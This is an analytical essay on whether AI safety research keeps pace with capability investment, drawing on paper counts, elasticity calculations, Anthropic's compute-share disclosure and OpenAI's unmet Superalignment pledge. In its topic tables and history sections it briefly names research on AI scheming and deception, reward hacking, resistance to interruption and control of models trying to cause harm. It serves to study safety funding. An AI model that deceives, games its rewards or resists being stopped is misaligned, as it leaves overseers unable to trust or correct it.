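# Does AI safety research grow with capability investment, or does it need policy support to keep pace?

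## What would it mean for AI safety research to keep pace?

AI safety research is research mainly intended to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) lists three branches of it: alignment, the attempt to make models pursue the goals their developers intend; interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model; and testing and evaluation. Capability investment is the money, computing power and staff that go into making AI systems able to do more, and it is rising fast. Some people hold that safety research grows as a by-product of this investment, and others that it lags unless governments support it.

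Safety and capability research compete for the same resources. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable general AI models) that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and paying customers. While a chip is running a safety experiment, it can't train the next model or earn revenue.

The by-product position starts from self-interest. A company that sells a chatbot loses customers when the chatbot gives them bad legal advice, so it has a reason to pay for safety training. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one company supplies a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The firms bear the cost of accidents, and competition generally pushes them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.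 The supplier may spend too little, because its safety work helps every firm that uses the model but it recovers only part of that benefit in fees. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, which is a large omission for anyone mainly worried about them.

The opposing position rests on who bears the harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, much AI-related harm falls on outsiders, legal liability for it remains unclear, and competing companies may have to trade faster releases against work on reducing risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally in *Existential Risks* (2002) that a lower risk of human extinction is a global public good. Everyone benefits whether or not they paid for it, so everyone has a reason to let others pay. Commercial interest may also steer companies away from particular questions.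 *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) points to their weak incentive to study or publish anything that might hurt sales or invite regulation.

Until recently, there was little direct evidence on either side. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) identified no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. It inferred a danger of underinvestment from economic theory and other industries, but acknowledged that companies' fear for their reputations might counteract it. Surveys don't help much. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a poll by Grace and colleagues in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority, but experts could give that answer whether safety research's share was rising or falling.

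### Amount and share

"Keeping pace" can mean that the amount of safety research grows, that its share of AI research holds steady or rises, or that there is enough of it for the risk.

The weakest test of keeping pace is whether safety research grows in absolute terms, and almost any part of a booming industry passes it. In Gan's reference scenario, a lab gives safety a constant 5% of its computing power. The lab's total doubles every six months, so safety researchers' computing power does too.

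The share is a stricter test. Write S for safety research and C for capability investment, in the same units (dollars, chips or researchers). Then

share = S / (S + C)

Whether the share rises depends on the elasticity of safety research, the percentage by which S grows when C grows by one percent. If the elasticity is a constant e, S is proportional to C^e, and S/C is proportional to C^(e − 1). As C grows, both S/C and the share rise if e is above one, stay constant if e equals one, and fall if e is below one.

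Suppose S = 2 and C = 100, which gives a share of 1.96%. Now let C grow tenfold, to 1,000, so that S grows by a factor of 10^e:

| Elasticity | Safety research afterwards | Growth in safety research | Safety share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12.6 | 6.3 times | about 1.2% |
| 1.0 | 20 | 10 times | 1.96% |
| 1.2 | 31.7 | 15.8 times | about 3.1% |

Safety research grows more than sixfold even when its share falls by more than a third, so a lab or a government could truthfully announce record spending on safety in all three cases.

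Published figures for the share do not always use this formula. In Gan's scenario, the lab puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Safety therefore gets 5% of all computing power but 9% of research computing power. Two labs with this same split would appear to differ if one reported the first figure and the other reported the second.

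Deciding what counts toward S is harder. ETO, a research-tracking project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found no authoritative definition of safety research and wrote its own. Its definition includes robustness, explainability and bias, but excludes most work on privacy and much policy research. ETO's staff labelled a sample of articles, and a classifier trained with the help of those labels sorted the rest, so the counts are estimates. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported that even under this broad definition, safety made up a small fraction of AI research in both the United States and China. Other counts include only work on frontier models and on models that pursue unintended goals. By one such count, safety's share of papers at the main machine-learning conferences has risen since 2019.

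A rising total of safety papers can also hide a change in what researchers study. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to about a third in 2025, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The early percentages are shaky because some years in the count have fewer than 50 safety papers. Growth in the total would do little to reassure someone who thinks the hardest problems are theoretical.

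Some work improves both safety and capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give the example of training models on users' preferences. Some researchers present this as safety work, but users prefer smarter models, so the training tends to make models more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika call such side effects capabilities externalities. They ask researchers to measure gains on both a safety metric and general tests such as image-recognition accuracy, and to aim for safety improvements beyond what ordinary progress would have delivered. Few budgets separate those improvements from general capability gains. If a lab counts product-improving work as safety, its safety spending will tend to follow its capability spending, and the measured elasticity will be near one because of how the lab classifies the work.

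### Sufficiency and the safety tax

In the strictest sense, safety research keeps pace only if it is sufficient for the risk. Bengio had something like this in mind in February 2026 when he described a gap between the pace of technological advance and the ability to implement effective safeguards, in a statement that appears in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

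Safety's share of spending cannot show whether safety research is keeping pace, because the amount of safety work a technology needs may change as the technology becomes more capable. Some writers on AI risk describe this need as a "safety tax", meaning the spending on safety, as a proportion of spending on capability, that keeps a technology safe at a given level of capability. (A tax of 10% means S/C = 0.1, or a safety share of 9.1%.) For some problems, the required work levels off. Engineers found error-correcting codes for noisy signals and have applied them cheaply ever since. In computer security, the work has never levelled off, because each new layer of software opens new routes of attack. Many problems probably combine the two patterns, requiring a large effort at the start and smaller ongoing spending after that.

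The earlier example shows that a rising share is neither necessary nor sufficient for there to be enough safety research. Suppose that at C = 1,000 the required amount of safety research is 5% of C, or 50 units. An elasticity of 1.2 raises the share but yields only 31.7 units; reaching 50 would have taken an elasticity of about 1.4. Suppose instead that somebody solved the main problem early and the requirement levelled off at 10 units. An elasticity of 0.8 would then be enough, because it yields 12.6 units even though the share falls.

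The tax could change more for AI than for most technologies because AI systems can do AI research. It will rise if they automate capability work sooner than safety work, which is plausible because capability progress may be easier to score, and fall if safety work turns out to be easier to automate. One guess is that the tax will peak when AI systems are mildly to moderately beyond human ability, because they would be powerful enough for a failure to be irreversible but too new for anyone to have a settled theory of how to control them. Nobody has built such systems, so this guess could easily be wrong in either direction.

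The speed of development matters as well as the share of research devoted to safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which safety research extends the range of capability that developers can handle safely while other research advances the capability frontier. If development runs twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it, so a constant share allows less preparation at each level of capability. The danger does not necessarily grow as a result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that new capabilities can arrive faster than responses to them without a widening gap, since existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour or the developer may delay the release. The gap widens when capability grows faster than control. There is no agreed scale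 for measuring both, which is one reason most empirical work measures only the share.

In Gan's scenario, the risk remains enormous even after safety research gets a larger share of computing power. The scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, most heavily in the early months, lowers that to 51%. Both numbers come from assumed risk judgments and are not forecasts.

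### Differential technological development

A government worried about this gap could speed up some AI work while slowing other work. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. According to the EA Forum entry *Differential progress*, he offered it as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole.

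Bostrom argued that bans are weak because somebody will probably build any feasible technology with large commercial value, and for some technologies a single breach would be fatal. But governments can still influence the order in which technologies arrive. He wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to advance ahead of biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating nanomachines to exist before many groups could make the machines. *Differential technology development*, a working paper by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, gives low-emission technology as an example that has already received this preferential treatment, and suggests that the principle could inform public research funding, regulation and philanthropy.

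Applied to AI, the principle means that safety research should run ahead of capability, which requires either an elasticity above one or a burst of safety work before the capability arrives. Deciding which technologies are protective is hard. In the same essay, Bostrom put superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth having early because it could help with other risks, such as nanotechnology. A reader who fears AI more than nanotechnology would reach the opposite conclusion from the same principle.

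### Forms of policy support

Policy support is government action that sustains research. The main instruments are:

- Grants: a public agency pays researchers for work that companies have little reason to fund.
- Public institutes: the government employs the researchers, as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do to test advanced models.
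- Set-asides: a rule reserves a fixed part of a research budget for safety; Bengio and colleagues have called for at least a third, for safety and ethical use together.
- Tax measures: companies that do safety research pay less tax, or a tax on AI chips pays for the research.
- Regulation: companies must meet a safety standard, and do whatever research that takes.
- Liability: companies pay for the harm their systems cause.
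- Mandatory insurance: companies must buy cover against catastrophic harm, and insurers can charge riskier ones more.

### Separating the causes

A rise in the safety share can't settle which of the two positions is right, because outside support can also raise it, as the numbers above illustrate. If a field has an unaided elasticity of 0.8 and capability investment grows tenfold, safety research would grow from 2 to 12.6 without help. If government funding and regulation, along with students and donors drawn in by public alarm, multiply that by 2.5, it reaches about 31.5. An elasticity of 1.2 would have produced almost the same total with no help. Without further support, however, the share would fall in the first case and keep rising in the second.

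Recent years look much like this. In 2023, as capability spending climbed, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning charity, asked AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful models for at least six months, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the alignment of superintelligent AI, and the British government founded what is now UK AISI. These causes also reinforce one another. If more capable models alarm the public, and an alarmed public demands policy, then safety research does grow with capability investment, but only through politics, and political support can end.

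More useful evidence comes from cases where one cause changes and the others stay the same. The clearest is when policy support falls while capability spending continues. If safety research is a by-product of that spending, its share should hold steady; if it depends on policy support, its share should stall or fall. Researchers can also compare companies bound by a rule with similar companies that are exempt, or look at the order of events, such as whether labs hire safety staff after releasing new models or after new laws.

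Comparing countries can also help, if done with care. ETO found that the number of AI safety articles grew between 2019 and 2024 by 66% in the United States, 139% in Germany and 365% in China. Researchers in all three countries could follow the same worldwide advances in AI, so those advances alone cannot explain the differences. Policy might explain them, but so might a low starting point or faster growth in a country's AI research as a whole. The count also covers only articles in English. A fair test would compare safety's share of each country's AI research, year by year, with the dates of its policies.

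Even a clean cut in support can give a misleading picture of how much the research depended on it. Research takes years to publish, so the effect may show up late. Governments also tend to cut funding when a problem seems less pressing, which might have slowed the research anyway.

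## Has safety's share of published AI research risen?

Safety's share of papers accepted at the three main general machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, rose from about one in 300 in 2019 to about one in 12 in 2026. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used titles and abstracts to classify each of the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 as safety, ethics and fairness, reliability and explainability, or general capabilities. The safety class is narrow, covering frontier models and models that pursue unintended goals.

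| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2026 row lacks NeurIPS because the conference decides late in the year. Its *Call For Papers 2026* set September 24 as the date for notifying authors, so no version of the count includes those papers yet. They are unlikely to reverse the trend. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). If it accepts as many in 2026, the year's share would drop back to the 2025 level only if fewer than 1% of them were safety papers, and the three conferences have had similar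 shares in the count so far.

The elasticity formula can be applied here with other papers standing in for capability investment. Between 2019 and 2025, safety papers grew 83-fold and all other papers 4.3-fold:

e = ln(744 / 9) / ln(11,505 / 2,692) = 4.41 / 1.45 ≈ 3.0

A 1% increase in other papers thus went with an increase of about 3% in safety papers, an elasticity of about 3. This result depends little on the 2019 count of nine safety papers. If the classifier had missed half of that year's safety papers and the true number was 18, the elasticity would be 2.6, and starting from 2020 gives 2.9. The elasticity varies a lot from year to year, from 4.8 between 2023 and 2024 to 2.3 between 2024 and 2025. A value of 3 describes a topic growing rapidly from almost nothing, and it couldn't last long, because two more doublings of the other papers would make safety more than half of everything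 the conferences accept.

A second count gives similar results. *Whose Safety?* covers 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences, including language-processing and AI-ethics venues, and finds that safety rose from 34 papers (0.5%) to 1,282 (6.4%). Ethics papers, which the same model classified in the same way, stayed at roughly 5–7% of the total. The two counts aren't independent, because they include three of the same conferences and use similar categories and language models from the same family. But *Whose Safety?* also used a model from a different developer to classify a sample, and the two models agreed on whether to include a paper as safety or ethics work for 98% of the sample. They agreed less on whether safety or ethics was central to a paper, so the exact totals are less certain than the trend.

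### Papers and spending

Safety papers' elasticity of 3 with respect to other papers is weak evidence of how safety research responds to money. The other papers include theory, image recognition and scientific applications, much of it from universities, whereas the largest capability investments go into chips and staff at companies that don't publish everything they learn. Spending can also grow much faster than the number of papers. If capability spending had grown tenfold between 2019 and 2025, the 83-fold growth in safety papers would imply an elasticity of 1.9. If spending had grown a hundredfold, the elasticity would be 0.96, meaning safety papers had grown slightly more slowly than spending.

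Even with the right spending figures, the calculation would show only that two things grew together. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) traces the exponential growth of five AI conferences from 2017 to 2025. It notes that this growth is consistent with rising investment, a larger research community and easier publishing, but does not try to establish the cause.

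### The broad count

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) searches a far larger body of literature and uses a far broader definition of safety research. ETO estimates that researchers released about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023, and that annual output slightly more than quadrupled, growing by 312%. But safety still made up only about 2% of AI research because the rest was growing too. The previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, reported 315% growth between 2017 and 2022 and the same 2% share.

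A steady share would mean an elasticity close to one, but the published figure is too coarse to establish that the share was steady. Any share from 1.5% to 2.5% rounds to 2%, so it could have risen by up to two-thirds without changing the published figure.

ETO has since published figures by country for 2019 to 2024:

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article |
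|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 48.1 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 35.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 32.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 37.8 |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 13.0 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 39.8 |

The United States has the largest total and the slowest growth in the table, about 11% a year. India's output grew almost sixteenfold from a very low base. Other researchers cite India's articles much less, though newer articles have also had less time to collect citations. These figures measure the amount of safety research, not its share of each country's AI research.

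Comparing one edition with another is also unreliable. In the edition covering 2018 to 2023, 30% of about 45,000 articles, or roughly 13,500, had an American author. The later table lists only 11,829 for 2019 to 2024, even though it replaces 2018 with 2024, when American output was presumably higher. ETO must have changed its data or its classifier, or had author information for fewer articles.

### Why the counts disagree

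The sources disagree partly because they cover different periods. ETO's share of about 2% is for a period ending in 2023, when safety's share in the conference count was 1.5%. The steep rise came in 2024 and afterwards. The two sources are therefore close on safety's share in 2023, but their growth rates differ.

Definitions account for much of that difference. Prominent clusters in ETO's earlier edition include data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and gender bias. Many researchers were already working on these subjects before language models became widespread, so the broad count starts from a large base, and the same number of new papers produces a smaller percentage increase. The figures in *Whose Safety?* show the size of this effect. Its narrow safety class has an elasticity of 3.6 to other papers between 2020 and 2025. With ethics papers added, the combined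 share rises from 5.1% to 12.4%, and the elasticity falls to 2.0. Adding reliability and explainability, as ETO does, might lower it further.

Other classifications define safety research differently. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* used a language model to sort papers into eight safety clusters, including one for bias. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review with a broad definition, found that the largest group of papers developed and tested algorithms, for instance to make classifiers withstand noise or deliberate attack, or to make a model forget some of its training data. Much of this would count as ordinary reliability work under a narrower definition.

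The narrow definition is also biased. *Whose Safety?* classifies papers on attacks against image classifiers as reliability research and papers on attacks against language models as safety research. A group that switched from image classifiers to language models in 2023 would have raised the safety share while doing much the same kind of work. Some of the rise must come from such switches, but neither narrow count shows how much.

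The two sources also use different denominators. ETO compares safety research with all AI research that has an English title and abstract, including many papers that apply standard methods in other fields and whose authors have little reason to write about frontier models. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS select for people working on the methods themselves, so a new concern about language models would show up there sooner.

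*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) grouped papers from 2020 to 2025 by the similarity of their content, instead of using a fixed definition of safety, and tracked each group's growth. Safety and robustness topics grew fastest in both papers and citations. This supports the direction of change in the conference figures, but because the analysis combines safety with robustness, it doesn't show how much of the growth was in safety research narrowly defined.

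### Which topics grew

The growth is very uneven. Interpretability is the largest topic in both narrow counts. Most of the rest is alignment training, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures), and adversarial robustness (the ability to withstand such attacks).

| Topic | Conference count, 2019–2026 | *Whose Safety?*, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
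| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms | 5 | 3 |
| Biorisk | 3 | 1 |
| All safety papers, including other topics | 2,328 | 2,182 |

Some of the rare topics are close to the centre of the public argument about AI risk. Nine papers in eight years dealt with control, the study of how to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it. Another rare topic is model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as deceptiveness, to study it. Scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people can't easily check, was more common, with 164 papers.

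The table shows that the small numbers are unreliable. *Whose Safety?* covers more conferences but includes only a fifth as many papers on dangerous-capability evaluations. It leaves out 2026, which may explain part of the gap, and differences in how the classifiers sorted papers probably explain some of the rest.

Even the trends among the largest topics depend on how papers are classified. In the conference count, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In *Whose Safety?*, interpretability made up more than half of the field in 2020 and then lost share, presumably because so much of the early robustness work concerned image classifiers and was put in another class. The number of papers rose from about 19 to more than 400 as interpretability's share fell.

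Some safety topics probably get more research partly because they are easier to study. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that interpretability suits universities because it doesn't require the largest models and lends itself to publication. Consistent with this, 94% of the safety papers covered in *Whose Safety?* rely on automated metrics, and fewer than 1% draw on systems in actual use. Topics that require privileged access to a frontier lab's models, or months of observation, are harder to turn into a conference paper.

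### Who is behind the growth

The conference count also records which safety papers have links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, based on a full-text search and a language model's check of whether each match was a real affiliation or acknowledgement. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available full text (16%) did. The number of papers with a link grew 30-fold, but papers without one rose from 4 to 804 and account for about 85% of the increase.

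These links include the frontier labs. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. Among charitable funders, Open Philanthropy has the most acknowledgements, with 120, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund with 10. The search's compilers estimate that it misses about 10% of affiliations, which is far too few to change the result.

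Most of the new papers come from researchers with no visible tie to dedicated safety funders or organisations. On its face, this favours the by-product position, because it is what we would expect if people move into safety as AI systems become more capable and more interesting to study. If those funders and organisations had produced the growth directly, their share of the papers should not have fallen.

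Papers with "no tracked tie" may still have had outside support, because the list covers only safety organisations and safety funders, and the published results do not count ordinary public grants. A professor's paper on language-model attacks, funded by a general computer-science grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), would most likely be among the 804. *SoSBench* (2025), a test of whether language models remain safe across six scientific domains, acknowledges grants from the NSF, the Office of Naval Research, the Air Force, the defence research agency DARPA and NASA, along with private support from the Sloan Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and IBM. Nobody has reported how many of the 804 had similar funding. If most did, the conference count shows growth without dedicated safety funding but with a great deal of government money.

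The institutions that publish the most make this a serious possibility. Five of the ten most prolific organisations in ETO's later figures are public universities or state academies: Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Berkeley, Georgia Tech and the Technical University of Munich. The ten most prolific companies together have at most 1,787 articles, about 3% of the world total, though companies contribute more at the elite conferences, as the numbers for DeepMind and OpenAI show. In China, the research group Concordia AI counted 57 frontier safety papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that the groups involved are concentrated in universities and that figures for targeted funding are lacking.

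The move to language models is another likely cause, and it would operate without any safety policy. Kommersant's *Кнут, пряник и галлюцинации* (2026) reports that ICLR accepted at most 100 papers directly about large language models in 2023 and 851 in 2026, while its total rose from 1,573 to 5,355. The language-model share of ICLR papers therefore rose at least 2.5-fold, while safety's share in the conference count rose about 5.5-fold over the same years. Researchers moving to language models could explain a good part of the rise in safety's share, but probably not all of it unless ICLR accepted well under 100 language-model papers in 2023.

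Safety research was also growing before chatbots. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, searched publication databases and found a marked increase from 2015 onwards, under a broad definition of safety research. Interpretability and explainability contributed the most. They attributed much of the growth to near-term applications in areas such as transport, medicine and robotics. Interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a system) and reward hacking (a system's exploitation of flaws in how it is scored) attracted much less work. Safety research therefore seems to grow as a by-product of AI development when a problem gets in the way of using AI, and less so when the problem matters mainly with more advanced systems. But Juric, Sandic and Brcic inferred the motive from the topics and did not examine who funded the research.

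### What a count of papers misses

Much safety research never reaches a conference. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected AI safety papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, they found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to the subject. The newest work often appears first in preprints and blogs, so they gathered papers from the websites of 35 organisations and from individual researchers, and acknowledged that this could bias the selection. Conference figures may therefore understate how much research is done on control and model organisms. They could also overstate the growth in safety research. If researchers who used to post their results on a blog now submit them to ICLR, safety's share of conference papers rises without any additional research.

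Both safety and capability research are sometimes kept secret. Juric, Sandic and Brcic mention that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early safety organisation, had decided not to publish most of its work for security reasons. Companies have commercial reasons to withhold capability research. If they withhold a larger proportion of it than of their safety research, published papers will overstate safety's share of their research.

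Paper counts also don't show how much the papers are worth. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started from about 350 papers, collected those that cited at least three of them, and used a language model to pick out and summarise the ones about safety. This produced close to 4,000 papers. Its creator, who was new to the field, judged most of them not to be substantive and thought academics write them mainly to earn citations and jobs. This is one person's impression, but the incentive he describes is real and would make the number of papers grow faster than useful knowledge. The conference count does not assess how much a paper reduces catastrophic risk, because its compilers found that language models judge this badly and that people can disagree about it too.

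Papers also differ enormously in cost, but in a count of papers, one student's proof has the same weight as an experiment that occupies a frontier lab's chips for a month.

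## How much of their money, computing power and staff do AI companies and donors give to safety?

Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety work in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026. Safety work included alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Anthropic published the figure that September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how much of its research AI systems do and how closely it oversees them. Measuring computing power accounts for unpublished work and for how much computing each experiment uses, which a count of papers misses.

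Anthropic also gave a figure of 12%, which journalists have read in two ways. Soni wrote in the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that safety's share of research carried out by AI itself rose to 12%. Infobae, Mint (*AI's role in building AI surging?*) and Business Today (*Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*) read it the same way. But EconoTimes, in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), took 12% to be the share of all research computing power used for AI-driven research, which would make it a measure of automation rather than safety.

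The Reuters reading is almost certainly right. Anthropic called its figures conservative because it had counted computing power as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. That explanation makes sense for two safety shares, but not for a measure of automation. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, also put safety's share at 6 to 12%, depending on the type of research.

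On this reading, the two figures put a limit on how much computing power AI-driven research used. Let a be its part of all research computing power, and s the safety share in the remaining research. Then

0.06 = 0.12a + s(1 − a)

Safety's share of the computing power in the remaining research can't be negative, so AI-driven research used at most half of the total. If it used 20%, for example, safety got 4.5% of the computing power in the remaining research. Safety's share may be lower there because the largest training runs, which are nearly all capability work, mostly fall outside the AI-driven category. The 12% share in AI-driven research is therefore weak evidence that AI systems speed up safety research more than capability research, and it is a measure of computing power used rather than knowledge gained.

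The 6% is a share of research computing power, which excludes the chips that serve customers. The comparable figure in Gan's scenario, described earlier, was 9%. If Anthropic also used 45% of its chips for customers, as Gan's imaginary lab does, safety would have received 3.3% of its total computing power.

The 6% figure may also understate Anthropic's effort, partly because of the rule about work that serves both aims and partly because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a huge model. A researcher who spends a month designing a way to supervise AI systems may use almost no computing power. No standard method exists for such measurements, according to Business Today, so another lab could report 10% for the same work by defining safety research differently. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures from inside the company. This would help ensure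 that it reports them honestly, but they would be comparable with other labs' figures only if those labs adopted the same definitions.

One week of data can't show a trend or give an elasticity, which requires safety and capability figures for at least two dates. A single week could also easily be unusual. Suppose a lab uses 6 units of computing power for safety and 94 for capability. If it then starts a training run that doubles the capability figure to 188, the safety share drops from 6% to 3.1%, although the safety researchers still have the same 6 units. A sample taken just after a big run had finished would instead overstate the usual safety share. Anthropic intends to publish the measures regularly, and a year of weekly figures would be far more useful than this single week.

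### What Anthropic told investors

Before it sells shares to the public, a company has to describe its finances and risks in a prospectus. Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's in September 2026. According to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026), Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft and described the returns on its safety investments as unclear. Anthropic filed publicly on October 26. The Indian Express (2026) gives revenue, losses, customer numbers and computing costs from the public version, but no total for safety spending.

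Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If all of it had gone to research, and the July week was typical, safety's 6% share would have been about $540 million, a rough upper limit. But much of the money went on serving customers. If half went to research, the safety figure would be about $270 million, and if a fifth did, about $107 million. These estimates exclude salaries, which may well be the larger cost for safety research that needs few chips.

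Anthropic told investors that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express's report on the September draft. Money looks like the least scarce of the three. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and another $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Computing power is scarcer. Anthropic expects demand for advanced AI to be limited "principally by the availability of compute", and it has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to future computing capacity. As long as that shortage lasts, the company faces the trade-off in Gan's model, however much cash it has.

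Time for safety work is also scarce. New models drive customer usage and therefore revenue, and Anthropic said it needs a continuous, overlapping series of releases to stay at the frontier. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also acknowledged new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them. More computing power for safety would not fully solve that problem, because some tests can't begin until the model exists.

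Anthropic also briefly states the by-product position in the filing, writing that it believes the market will reward reliable and trustworthy AI. But a prospectus is a poor guide to how much a company will sacrifice for safety, because companies write prospectuses to attract investors and list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. If he's right, the filing understates Anthropic's commitment to safety. Investors who bought shares based on that description might also object if the company later spent much more on safety.

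### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI had promised a far larger share three years earlier. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run many copies of it. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI said it was dedicating 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to this effort over the four years.

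The words "to date" matter a great deal. They fixed the amount by what OpenAI had in mid-2023, while its computing power was growing very fast. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the growth of OpenAI's spending on computing at about threefold a year. If capacity had grown at that rate from the day of the pledge, full delivery would have meant the following shares:

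| Years after the pledge | If the team could use the whole 20% throughout | If OpenAI spread the 20% evenly over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The growth rate is an assumption, since spending and capacity don't change at exactly the same rate. But under either interpretation, OpenAI could have kept the literal terms of its promise while the team's share of computing power fell below Anthropic's 6% within about two years.

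Sutskever and Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to new products. A few days later, Fortune reported that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to the 20% of computing power it had promised, and had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Fortune relied on about half a dozen unnamed people who knew the team's work, but Leike's public statement is consistent with their account.

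US senators asked OpenAI that summer whether it would honour the pledge. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied publicly that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. The percentage was the same, but the original pledge was for one research problem, whereas "safety efforts" could include filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT, which OpenAI would have had commercial reasons to do anyway. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures showing whether it met either version of the pledge.

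The episode counts against the idea that a lab's safety research automatically gets its share as the lab's supply of chips grows. OpenAI was expanding quickly and its leaders had publicly called the problem urgent, yet the team still didn't get enough chips. But this was only one team, and other safety work at OpenAI may have grown in the same months. Personal conflict also makes the episode harder to interpret, because Sutskever had joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023.

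### What the companies publish

Few figures are available from inside the labs, so some people have studied what the labs publish. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog between 2016 and 2025, 86 from Anthropic's between 2021 and 2025, and 233 papers from an index of Google DeepMind's work that starts in 2023. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a curve for each company to show how the safety share changed over time.

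The share rose at OpenAI and seemed to rise slightly at Google DeepMind. It fell steadily at Anthropic, the lab with the strongest reputation for safety. Finke concluded that this reputation mostly dates from around 2023, and that people judging Anthropic and OpenAI only by their recent output might rank them equally.

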